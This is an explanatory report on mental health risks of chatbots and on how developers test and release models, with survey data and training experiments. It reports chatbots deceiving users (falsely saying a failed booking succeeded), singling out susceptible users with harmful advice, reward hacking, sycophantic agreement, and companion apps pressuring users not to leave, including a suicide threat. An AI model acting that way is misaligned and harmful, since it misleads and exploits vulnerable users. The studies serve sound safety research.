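# Mental health safeguards and release decisions for conversational AI

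## Psychological risks of chatbots and the steps of a release

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing and then train further to give useful answers. Companies want people to like their chatbots and keep using them. Being warm, agreeable and always available can increase a chatbot's engagement, which is how much people use it, measured by messages, session length or return visits. But the same qualities can make matters worse for users who are suicidal, out of touch with reality, very lonely or very young. Developers try to prevent this with mental health safeguards, which include training methods, tests and product features. When a developer decides whether to release a new version or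 withdraw one, it has to weigh the risk to these users against its other goals for the product.

### General assistants and companion chatbots

General assistants such as ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks. A companion chatbot is one that people build or use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Well-known examples are Character.AI, where users talk with fictional characters, and Replika, which offers each user a lasting companion. In *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) scanned 110 companion platforms and found that these products are set apart by their makers' aim of creating emotionally meaningful contact, often highly personalised. Yet most of the one-sided attachments that people form with AI involve general-purpose tools.

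Whether a chatbot is an assistant or a companion therefore depends on its use as well as its design. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening because they have nobody else to talk to is using it as a companion, though OpenAI offers it as an assistant. General assistants also reach far more people than companion chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and 44% said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 3% Character.AI.

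### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

About half of US adults (49%) used chatbots in February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues. One in ten adults, or one in five chatbot users, used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% of adults used them for companionship. Searching for information was much more common, at 42%. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks down the same survey by age. The share using chatbots for emotional support falls from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over.

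Other surveys give higher numbers, largely because their questions are broader. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of the roughly 4,000 American internet users YouGov screened in May 2026 had social or emotional interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% of US adults had tried a companion app at least once and 8% called themselves frequent users. These figures are hard to reconcile with Pew's 3% for Character.AI, but Verasight's question included people who had tried such an app only once out of curiosity, and some respondents may have counted ChatGPT as one. Pew's 10% is probably the better guide to how many American adults knowingly turn to a chatbot for support, since the 27% also includes people whose conversations become personal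 along the way.

British figures are similar. The UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people and reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Enock and Margetts found in *Large Language Models in the UK* that 31% of regular UK users of language models turned to them for personal and emotional support.

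Young people and people who are already unwell are more vulnerable than other users. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Almost the same proportion, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. Of those who had asked a chatbot, 63% had told nobody about it, so a parent or doctor would often have no reason to ask how those conversations were going. Gawel reported in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have sought help with their mental health from it, rising to almost half among those in severe psychological distress.

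More than one billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). A problem that affects one in ten thousand of them would affect more than 100,000 people, and OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis are higher.

### The four risks

Developers now track four psychological risks: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, emotional reliance, and sycophancy.

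Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself, with or without the intention to die. Suicidal ideation means thinking about ending one's life, and ranges from a passing wish not to wake up to a settled intention with a plan. Clinicians treat a plan or a stated intention as a sign of greater danger. A chatbot can add to the danger by supplying harmful information, agreeing that a situation is hopeless, or missing the person's hints. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) therefore covers indirect signals as well as explicit statements.

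Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with what is real. The person may hear voices, think in a disordered way or hold delusions. Psychosis can occur in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and severe depression, or after a person takes certain drugs. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds with complete conviction despite clear evidence, and that other people from the same culture do not share. Unlike an ordinary mistake, it usually persists when others try to correct it. Mania is a period, typically of a week or more, of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy. People with mania sleep little, talk fast, feel unusually gifted or important, and may spend money or take risks that they later regret. Some also become psychotic.

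The specific danger here is delusion reinforcement, in which a chatbot affirms or builds on a user's false and fixed beliefs. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common among mental health emergencies and very intense. The company reasoned that its work on suicide already addressed depression at its most acute.

Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot that displaces relationships, obligations or well-being. Heavy use or fondness alone does not qualify. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 38% of people who used AI socially or emotionally agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with it. This does not establish reliance, since many people would say the same of a favourite radio programme. The 11% who would rather talk to their AI companion than to friends or family come closer to the definition,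 although this preference does not show that they have given up those relationships. Judging reliance requires information about the rest of a person's life, which a chatbot gets only from what the user types.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Besides flattery, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Sycophancy is a property of the model, but it can aggravate suicidal thoughts, psychosis and reliance, which concern the state of the user. It also affects people in good health, for instance when a model praises a poor business plan.

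Developers began testing for these risks at different times. OpenAI has long had baseline tests for suicide and self-harm. It began adding sycophancy tests in spring 2025, and that October it announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the standard tests for future models. Anthropic also tests for user well-being, including mental health, before release, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5.5. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests at release.

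### Why the same trait helps one user and harms another

Warmth is the clearest example of a chatbot trait that can help one user and harm another. A person with suicidal thoughts who gets a cold or evasive reply may close the window, while a warm reply may keep them talking long enough to accept the suggestion of a helpline or a friend. But a person who believes that the neighbours are reading their mind may take the same sympathetic tone as confirmation.

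OpenAI has published a sample reply that tries to separate the two effects. The user in the example reports that aircraft hover over the house, steal thoughts and insert new ones. The reply warmly acknowledges the user's fear, says plainly that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts, offers a calming exercise and suggests people to contact. Responding this way is harder than it looks because a frightened user may well prefer a reply that agrees with the belief.

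Encouragement can also help or harm. Urging someone with depression to start a project may do them good, but someone in a manic state who has just decided to put all their savings into an invention needs to slow down. Round-the-clock availability comforts a lonely person at three in the morning, but it can also help keep a manic person awake, and loss of sleep can make mania worse. Memory of past conversations spares people from explaining a bereavement repeatedly, but it can carry a false belief from one conversation into the next. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happens generally.

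A change that protects one group can harm another. The blogger epachesky writes in *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail* that some interventions in SIM-VAIL, an audit of chatbots by Weilhammer and colleagues (2026), helped with certain mental health problems but were harmful for others. Tailoring the reply to the person would avoid this, but a general assistant usually has no diagnosis to work from.

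User satisfaction does not establish that a chatbot's advice is good. In the RAND survey, 92% of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers cautioned that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter rather than the quality of the advice.

### The steps of a release

OpenAI described its release process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which it published after withdrawing a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Other developers' procedures differ in detail, but the main steps are common in the industry.

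The process starts with post-training, which turns a model that continues text into one that behaves like an assistant. Developers first train the model on many examples of ideal replies, written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The company's researchers choose the reward signals and how much weight each one gets. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. These signals can conflict, since people sometimes like an answer because it is wrong in a way that favours them. Researchers often test small changes separately before merging them into a single candidate model, which may behave in ways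 that the separate tests did not reveal.

The candidate then goes through offline evaluation, in which developers run it on stored or simulated conversations before real users talk to it. In some tests, a second language model acts as a simulated user in a long conversation. An automated judge, another language model, often grades the replies against a rubric. For mental health, OpenAI draws on a behaviour taxonomy, a written guide that classifies sensitive conversations and describes desired and undesired replies. The company picks difficult cases, so the failure rate on such a test does not indicate how often the model fails in everyday use. The system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) reports test results from October 2026, with sections on mental health conversations, simulated adversarial users and replies to people under 18.

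At this step, the company itself decides which results are launch-blocking, meaning serious enough to stop a release. Until the spring of 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users, although it also checked answers about suicide and health. It has since promised to treat personality and other aspects of behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a launch.

Experts also test the model by hand. At OpenAI, experienced model designers hold long conversations with each candidate to judge whether it feels right, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Red teams of staff and outsiders try to provoke harmful replies from the most advanced models. More than 170 clinicians advised OpenAI in its 2025 work on sensitive conversations, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the safety of the model's replies, but the company decides how to use their advice.

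The next step is an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. Developers compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired replies, and patterns of use. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, but that it does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. None of these measures would reveal that a user's delusion had deepened. A small test group may also include very few people in crisis, because such crises are rare among users.

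The developer then decides whether to launch, based on the test scores, the experts' impressions and the A/B results. In its account, OpenAI attributes this decision to the company as a whole and names no responsible person or committee. If the launch is approved, the developer usually releases the new version in stages to a growing share of users. At each stage, the staff in charge can continue, pause or reverse the rollout. OpenAI has also planned an optional "alpha" phase before some launches, in which volunteers try the model and comment on it.

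Monitoring begins as soon as the model is released to the public. Staff track user feedback and internal measurements, and may have samples of live conversations graded against the taxonomy. They can address a modest problem by rewriting the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which is much quicker than retraining it. If that is not enough, the company can return users to an earlier version.

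Retirement means permanently removing a model from service, usually because a newer one has replaced it. The old model may have had nothing wrong with it, and some users may be attached to it. Even temporary interruptions can upset people. During Character.AI outages, the AI Security Institute saw spikes in negative posts in a Reddit community of the service's users, some of whom described withdrawal symptoms.

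## How user approval and engagement shape a chatbot

During training, users' ratings help determine which replies a chatbot learns to give. Before release, usage figures help the company choose between candidate models. Product teams then add features such as voices, memory and notifications, which affect how often people come back and how hard they find it to leave.

### From ratings to a reward signal

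Some chatbots let users attach a heart to a reply, in addition to giving thumbs ratings and choosing between paired replies. Paid annotators also compare replies using written guidelines. People cannot judge every reply a model writes during training, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge them.

For side-by-side comparisons, the usual method gives each reply a score r and assumes that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to match the predicted choices to the real ones as closely as possible. A heart or thumbs-up involves no comparison, so the reward model instead estimates the chance that a reply will receive one. In both cases, the model learns what people approved of, whatever their reasons.

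*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the "Love" reactions that people can attach to replies from its Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one, so the team built a training set of one million examples in which 10% had a Love reaction. It chose this signal partly because users who gave more Love reactions were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A rate of Love reactions ten percentage points higher on a new user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs-up.

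Users gave hearts most often in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and often when ending a chat on a warm note. They rarely gave hearts to refusals, even justified ones, so the reward model sometimes scored good refusals too low. Filtering the data barely helped. The team relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live A/B test, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the version trained without them, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. Both did worse on helpfulness and safety in offline tests, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% gain means roughly three extra hearts per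 10,000 replies, but everyone who used that version got the bubblier tone.

Too much weight on hearts also led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The chatbot kept closing with "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often give hearts at the end of a conversation.

### How the weights favour honesty or flattery

A simplified formula shows why the weight on user feedback matters:

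R = (1 − w)·P + w·F

R is the total reward for a reply. P is the score from the primary reward, which reflects what the developer wants, such as correct and helpful answers. F is the score for user feedback, and w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on that feedback.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. To use invented numbers, an honest reply scores P = 0.8 and F = 0.5, while a flattering one scores P = 0.6 and F = 0.9. The total score is then 0.8 − 0.3w for the honest reply and 0.6 + 0.3w for the flattering one.

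| Weight on feedback (w) | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The two totals are equal when w is one third. Above that point, training favours flattery, although neither reply has changed.

In general, the flattering reply scores higher once w, the weight on feedback, exceeds a / (a + b), where a is the honest reply's lead on the primary reward and b is the flattering reply's lead on feedback. Here that threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third. A developer can protect honesty by lowering w or by making the primary reward penalise flattery more heavily. If the primary reward scores the two replies equally, a is zero and any weight on feedback favours flattery.

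The tipping point can also differ between users. If one group responded so strongly to praise that the flattering reply led by 0.8 on feedback (again an invented number), their tipping point would fall to 0.2. With w at 0.25, training would favour honesty for most people and flattery for this group, provided the model could recognise them from the conversation.

Real training is more complicated than adding up three scores for every reply. Han and colleagues, for instance, applied each reward to its own set of prompts. But the balance between signals still matters in practice. OpenAI believes its April 2025 GPT-4o update became sycophantic partly because a new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, combined with other changes, weakened the primary reward.

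### Training that singles out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval could make a model treat susceptible people differently. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations began from about 128,000 different situations, including therapy-style talks, travel bookings, decisions about risky behaviour and political questions.

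When all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. In the therapy-style conversations, it began to encourage drug use, violence or theft if the user wanted to hear that. In the booking conversations, a software error hidden from the user prevented the booking, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, giving them background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so the model could use other clues to identify them.

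Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to prevent this, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, though, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk people out of making it, which is harder to notice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the trained model's scores matched those of the original. A test that averages over ordinary prompts can miss behaviour that only a few people encounter.

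All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which ones would reward harmful replies. They acknowledge that some situations were unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can make a chatbot single out a small group of users, but it cannot show how often real users' ratings would have that effect.

### Training for warmth

Training a model to sound warmer can make it less reliable, even without any user ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone without changing the facts. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods,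 conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models were on average 7.4 percentage points more likely to answer wrongly. The gap was 8.6 points on medical questions. It grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

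The researchers checked whether something other than warmth could explain this. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap to 7 points. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

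Most of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem. However, Ibrahim and colleagues mainly asked questions with clear right answers, and commercial developers may use more sophisticated training that avoids some of the errors. People also may not often share something sad while asking a factual question.

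### Choosing between versions by how much people use them

Usage can influence a product even if it isn't part of the training reward. If a company has two candidate models and releases the one that people return to more often, it selects for whatever made them return.

The companion platform Chai openly optimized its chatbots for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model built from records of how users interacted with them. The chatbot drafted several replies, and the system rejected those the reward model scored as less engaging. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. Chai used a small early model, so the percentages may not carry over to current chatbots.

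Meta found that it could predict some of these results before a live test. Across ten versions of its chatbot, the average score from the model that predicts hearts correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using such scores to block versions that users would like less, alongside separate checks on safety and accuracy. Those checks matter because users may like a version less when it contradicts them more, even if it is right. Han and colleagues also warn that retention is much harder to predict than hearts.

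### Features that encourage attachment

Companion apps commonly let people choose a character's background, personality, avatar and voice. With memory, the character can bring up earlier conversations as a friend would, and notifications remind people of it when the app is closed. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes a Replika feature that projects the companion into the user's room, and Nika AI characters that write a journal entry about their feelings after a conversation passes fifty exchanges.

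Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. The companions kept coaxing users into further conversation, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. Some made unwanted sexual advances, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited people online, partly by contacting those who had posted publicly about their experiences, so the study cannot show how common such behaviour is.

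Emotional language tends to accompany longer use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that, in the logs it analyses, the rest of a conversation was on average more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. But people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to express romantic feelings, so this does not prove that romance kept them talking. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that the influence runs both ways, with social cues encouraging emotional reliance and reliance leading to more use.

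### Replies that discourage leaving

The evidence is firmer on what happens when people try to end a chat. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. On three systems, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. These farewells give an app a clear sign that the user is about to leave.

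The researchers then said goodbye to six apps and collected 200 replies from each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each short conversation, except for the goodbye, which came from a prepared list. The researchers judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, demanding an answer and hinting at something the user would miss.

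To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
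| Role-played grabbing of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaint that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. A hint of one more thing made them curious, while the other manipulative replies mostly made them angry, which led them to write back. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about 75% repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% answered politely. An engagement chart would show all of those messages as extra use.

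In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the chatbot role-played grabbing the user, and 43 after it hinted at one more thing. A company that watched for complaints and cancellations might therefore remove the crudest tactics and keep the one that held people longest.

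The extra time was short, and the participants were paid and new to the chatbot, so the effect on long-standing users could be larger or smaller. A follow-up experiment found no difference between people who had chatted for 5 minutes and those who had chatted for 15, which suggests that the hint's effect does not depend on long acquaintance. We also cannot tell from the replies whether a company designed them to keep people online. On Character.AI, for example, users create many of the characters, and a clingy reply may come from the character's role.

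General assistants behave in related ways. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for nine kinds of behaviour, including flattery, presenting themselves as a substitute for human relationships, and "engagement hooks" that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. xAI's Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. Models with downloadable weights from DeepSeek and Alibaba failed about 60%. The researchers built the checks around messages that had already caused older models to fail, so everyday failure rates are probably lower. A failure means that a reply broke the researchers' rules, which does not show that it harmed anyone.

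The trend at xAI is encouraging because it suggests that developers can change these habits quickly. Grok-3 failed 67.3% of the checks, the worst result, and Grok-4.7 achieved the best 19 months later. But failure rates rose in longer conversations, where attachment has more time to develop.

### What developers say they want

In August 2025, OpenAI played down time spent as a measure and said that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product has worked. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, not just whether someone liked an answer in the moment. However, it tracked return visits and saw them as evidence of usefulness, and it hoped satisfied users would subscribe "for the long haul".

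A ChatGPT subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee brings in the same revenue whether they send ten messages or a thousand, and every reply costs OpenAI money to generate. OpenAI therefore has little financial reason to prolong a subscriber's conversations, but it does have a reason to keep that person from cancelling. Return visits are hard to interpret, since someone may come back every day because ChatGPT helps with their work or because they have stopped talking to anyone else.

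Companion app companies have a more direct interest in attachment because they sell companionship. Chai's researchers described engagement and retention as their goal. According to De Freitas and colleagues, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising, which makes time in the app valuable even when users buy nothing, and every app in their audit except Flourish sold premium extras. These incentives do not fully predict the apps' behaviour, though. Chai had advertising and a published method for increasing engagement, but its replies to goodbyes were the least manipulative of the five commercial companions.

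*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) criticises general chatbots as well, arguing that their warmth, validation and lack of natural stopping points serve companies better than users. Human conversations usually end, and therapists leave time between sessions so that patients can reflect and practise coping on their own. A chatbot that always asks another question leaves the user to end the conversation, which is hardest for someone already emotionally involved. Break reminders address part of this problem, but users can dismiss them with a tap.

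### The case for warmth

None of this means that chatbots should be cold. People value warmth, and earlier work by De Freitas and colleagues found that companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, largely because users feel heard. Chen and Hiniker also acknowledge that AI companions can provide emotional support. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the cold models gave more reliable facts than the warm ones, but a cold reply can drive away someone in distress. The main tests did not examine whether a frightened or grieving person would have kept talking.

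User feedback also has a legitimate place in training. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities, and found that heart reactions and helpfulness generally rose together. A developer that ignored user approval altogether could end up with a chatbot that follows the developer's guidelines but is unpleasant to use.

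People disagree about how much comfort a chatbot should offer. Under Huang and colleagues' rules, a model fails if it presents itself as able to comfort a distressed user or expresses feelings of its own. They wanted to avoid drawing people away from human relationships, and they accept that not everyone shares their values. Someone with nobody to call at night might reasonably prefer a chatbot that tries to console them. The rules do allow informed adults to ask for something different, such as role-play.

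Warmth is easier to separate from pressure to stay than from agreement. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the friendly farewell wished the user "a calm and peaceful day", and most people then left. Agreement is harder to separate because people often soften the truth to be kind, and models learn from what people write. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of kind disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They have not yet tested whether either approach would preserve both qualities.

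## What studies show about harm to users

To learn whether a chatbot harms people, researchers have to measure changes in its users, such as how lonely they feel, how much time they spend with others, or whether their symptoms get worse. A chatbot that flatters people or delays their goodbyes does not necessarily harm them. Randomised trials give the strongest evidence because they assign versions of a chatbot by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so a difference at the end probably comes from the chatbot. Studies that follow users without assigning them a chatbot can show whether the chatbot use or the problem tends to come first, but other differences between people may explain the result. Chat logs and clinical case reports describe the most severe harm in the most detail, but they rarely show what would have happened without the chatbot.

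### Time spent and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The team asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, though some talked for less. Participants were 40 years old on average, and most had never used a companion chatbot.

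The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking to the chatbot with three types of conversation. Participants typed, spoke to a chatbot with a neutral, professional voice, or spoke to one with a more expressive voice. They chose their own topics or received a daily prompt that was either personal (such as what they felt most grateful for) or impersonal (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

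Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (feeling a need for it and distress at being apart from it) and problematic use (compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life). The table gives the main estimates, adjusted for each person's starting level. A negative number means a better outcome.

| Comparison | Decided by chance? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
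|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal prompts instead of free choice | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These differences are small on scales that run from 1 to 4 for loneliness and 1 to 5 for dependence. People who used a voice chatbot did slightly better than those who typed, which counts against the idea that a more humanlike chatbot is always riskier. The advantage faded with longer daily use. At high levels of use, people who used the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than those who used text.

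Adjusting for time spent makes even the voice results less certain. People talked to the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average but typed for only 4.4, so the voice itself affected how long they stayed. At six minutes a day, the adjustment compares ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users, which partly undoes the random assignment.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, with daily averages ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28, so loneliness may have led them to talk more. If some participants went through a breakup in the second week, felt lonely and turned to the chatbot for company, heavy users would have ended up lonelier than light users even if the chatbot had no effect. Adjusting for loneliness at the start does not remove this problem, because the breakups came later.

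Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month across all conditions. Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. A developer could use the results when choosing between text and voice for light users, but they cannot show whether a daily time limit would make anyone less lonely.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to have more than thirty AI assistants blocked for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the 14-day group, roughly the distance between the 50th and 46th percentiles. That group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood, general well-being and working hours did not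 change significantly.

Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not company. Some said they had started asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. An assistant may therefore reduce human contact even when people use it mainly for practical tasks.

How much time people spent with AI each day before the trial made no difference to how much they benefited. This fits poorly with the idea that each extra minute makes a person lonelier, although people who had had their accounts longer benefited more.

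Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. All had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who felt they could not do without it may never have signed up. The gap in loneliness remained two weeks after the block ended, but 76% of the 14-day group answered that survey, compared with only 66% of the other group. The trial gives developers a reason to have an assistant suggest asking a colleague or friend. Because it removed every assistant at once, its results do not show which feature to change.

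### Friendliness and attachment

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged people to treat it as a friend. The 2,028 participants were the same British adults the AI Security Institute had surveyed about their emotional use of AI. Each talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

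The researchers wanted to vary the model's friendliness in controlled amounts. Users can override written instructions to a model, so the team used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it writes. A multiplier, λ, sets the vector's strength. At λ = 1, the model joked, expressed feelings and claimed life experiences. At 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths, to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to a model that either could or could not draw on their earlier chats.

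In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, users of the friendly versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew slightly from week to week. They were also more eager to seek AI companionship in the future. These effects peaked at a moderate friendliness setting (λ = 0.5). The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28.

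The AI's friendliness made no measurable difference to users' emotional or social health after four weeks. People felt a little better right after talking to a friendly version, but this effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants became sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that about four more people in every hundred would show this pattern if given a friendly version instead of a distant one. The pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction and does not by itself establish emotional reliance.

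The trial is directly relevant to how friendly a default personality should be. It also suggests that developers should run preference tests for weeks, because ratings from a first chat overstate how much people will keep enjoying a friendly model. Making the model as cold as possible also had a downside, since 15.8% of people felt worse after saying goodbye to the most distant version, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others. Access to earlier chats had little effect, but a month of short conversations is a weak test of a memory that builds up over years. Because the participants represented the general population, the results cannot show how friendliness affects someone who is suicidal or psychotic.

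### Flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether sycophancy changes how people see their own conduct. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the forum's users had judged that the writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

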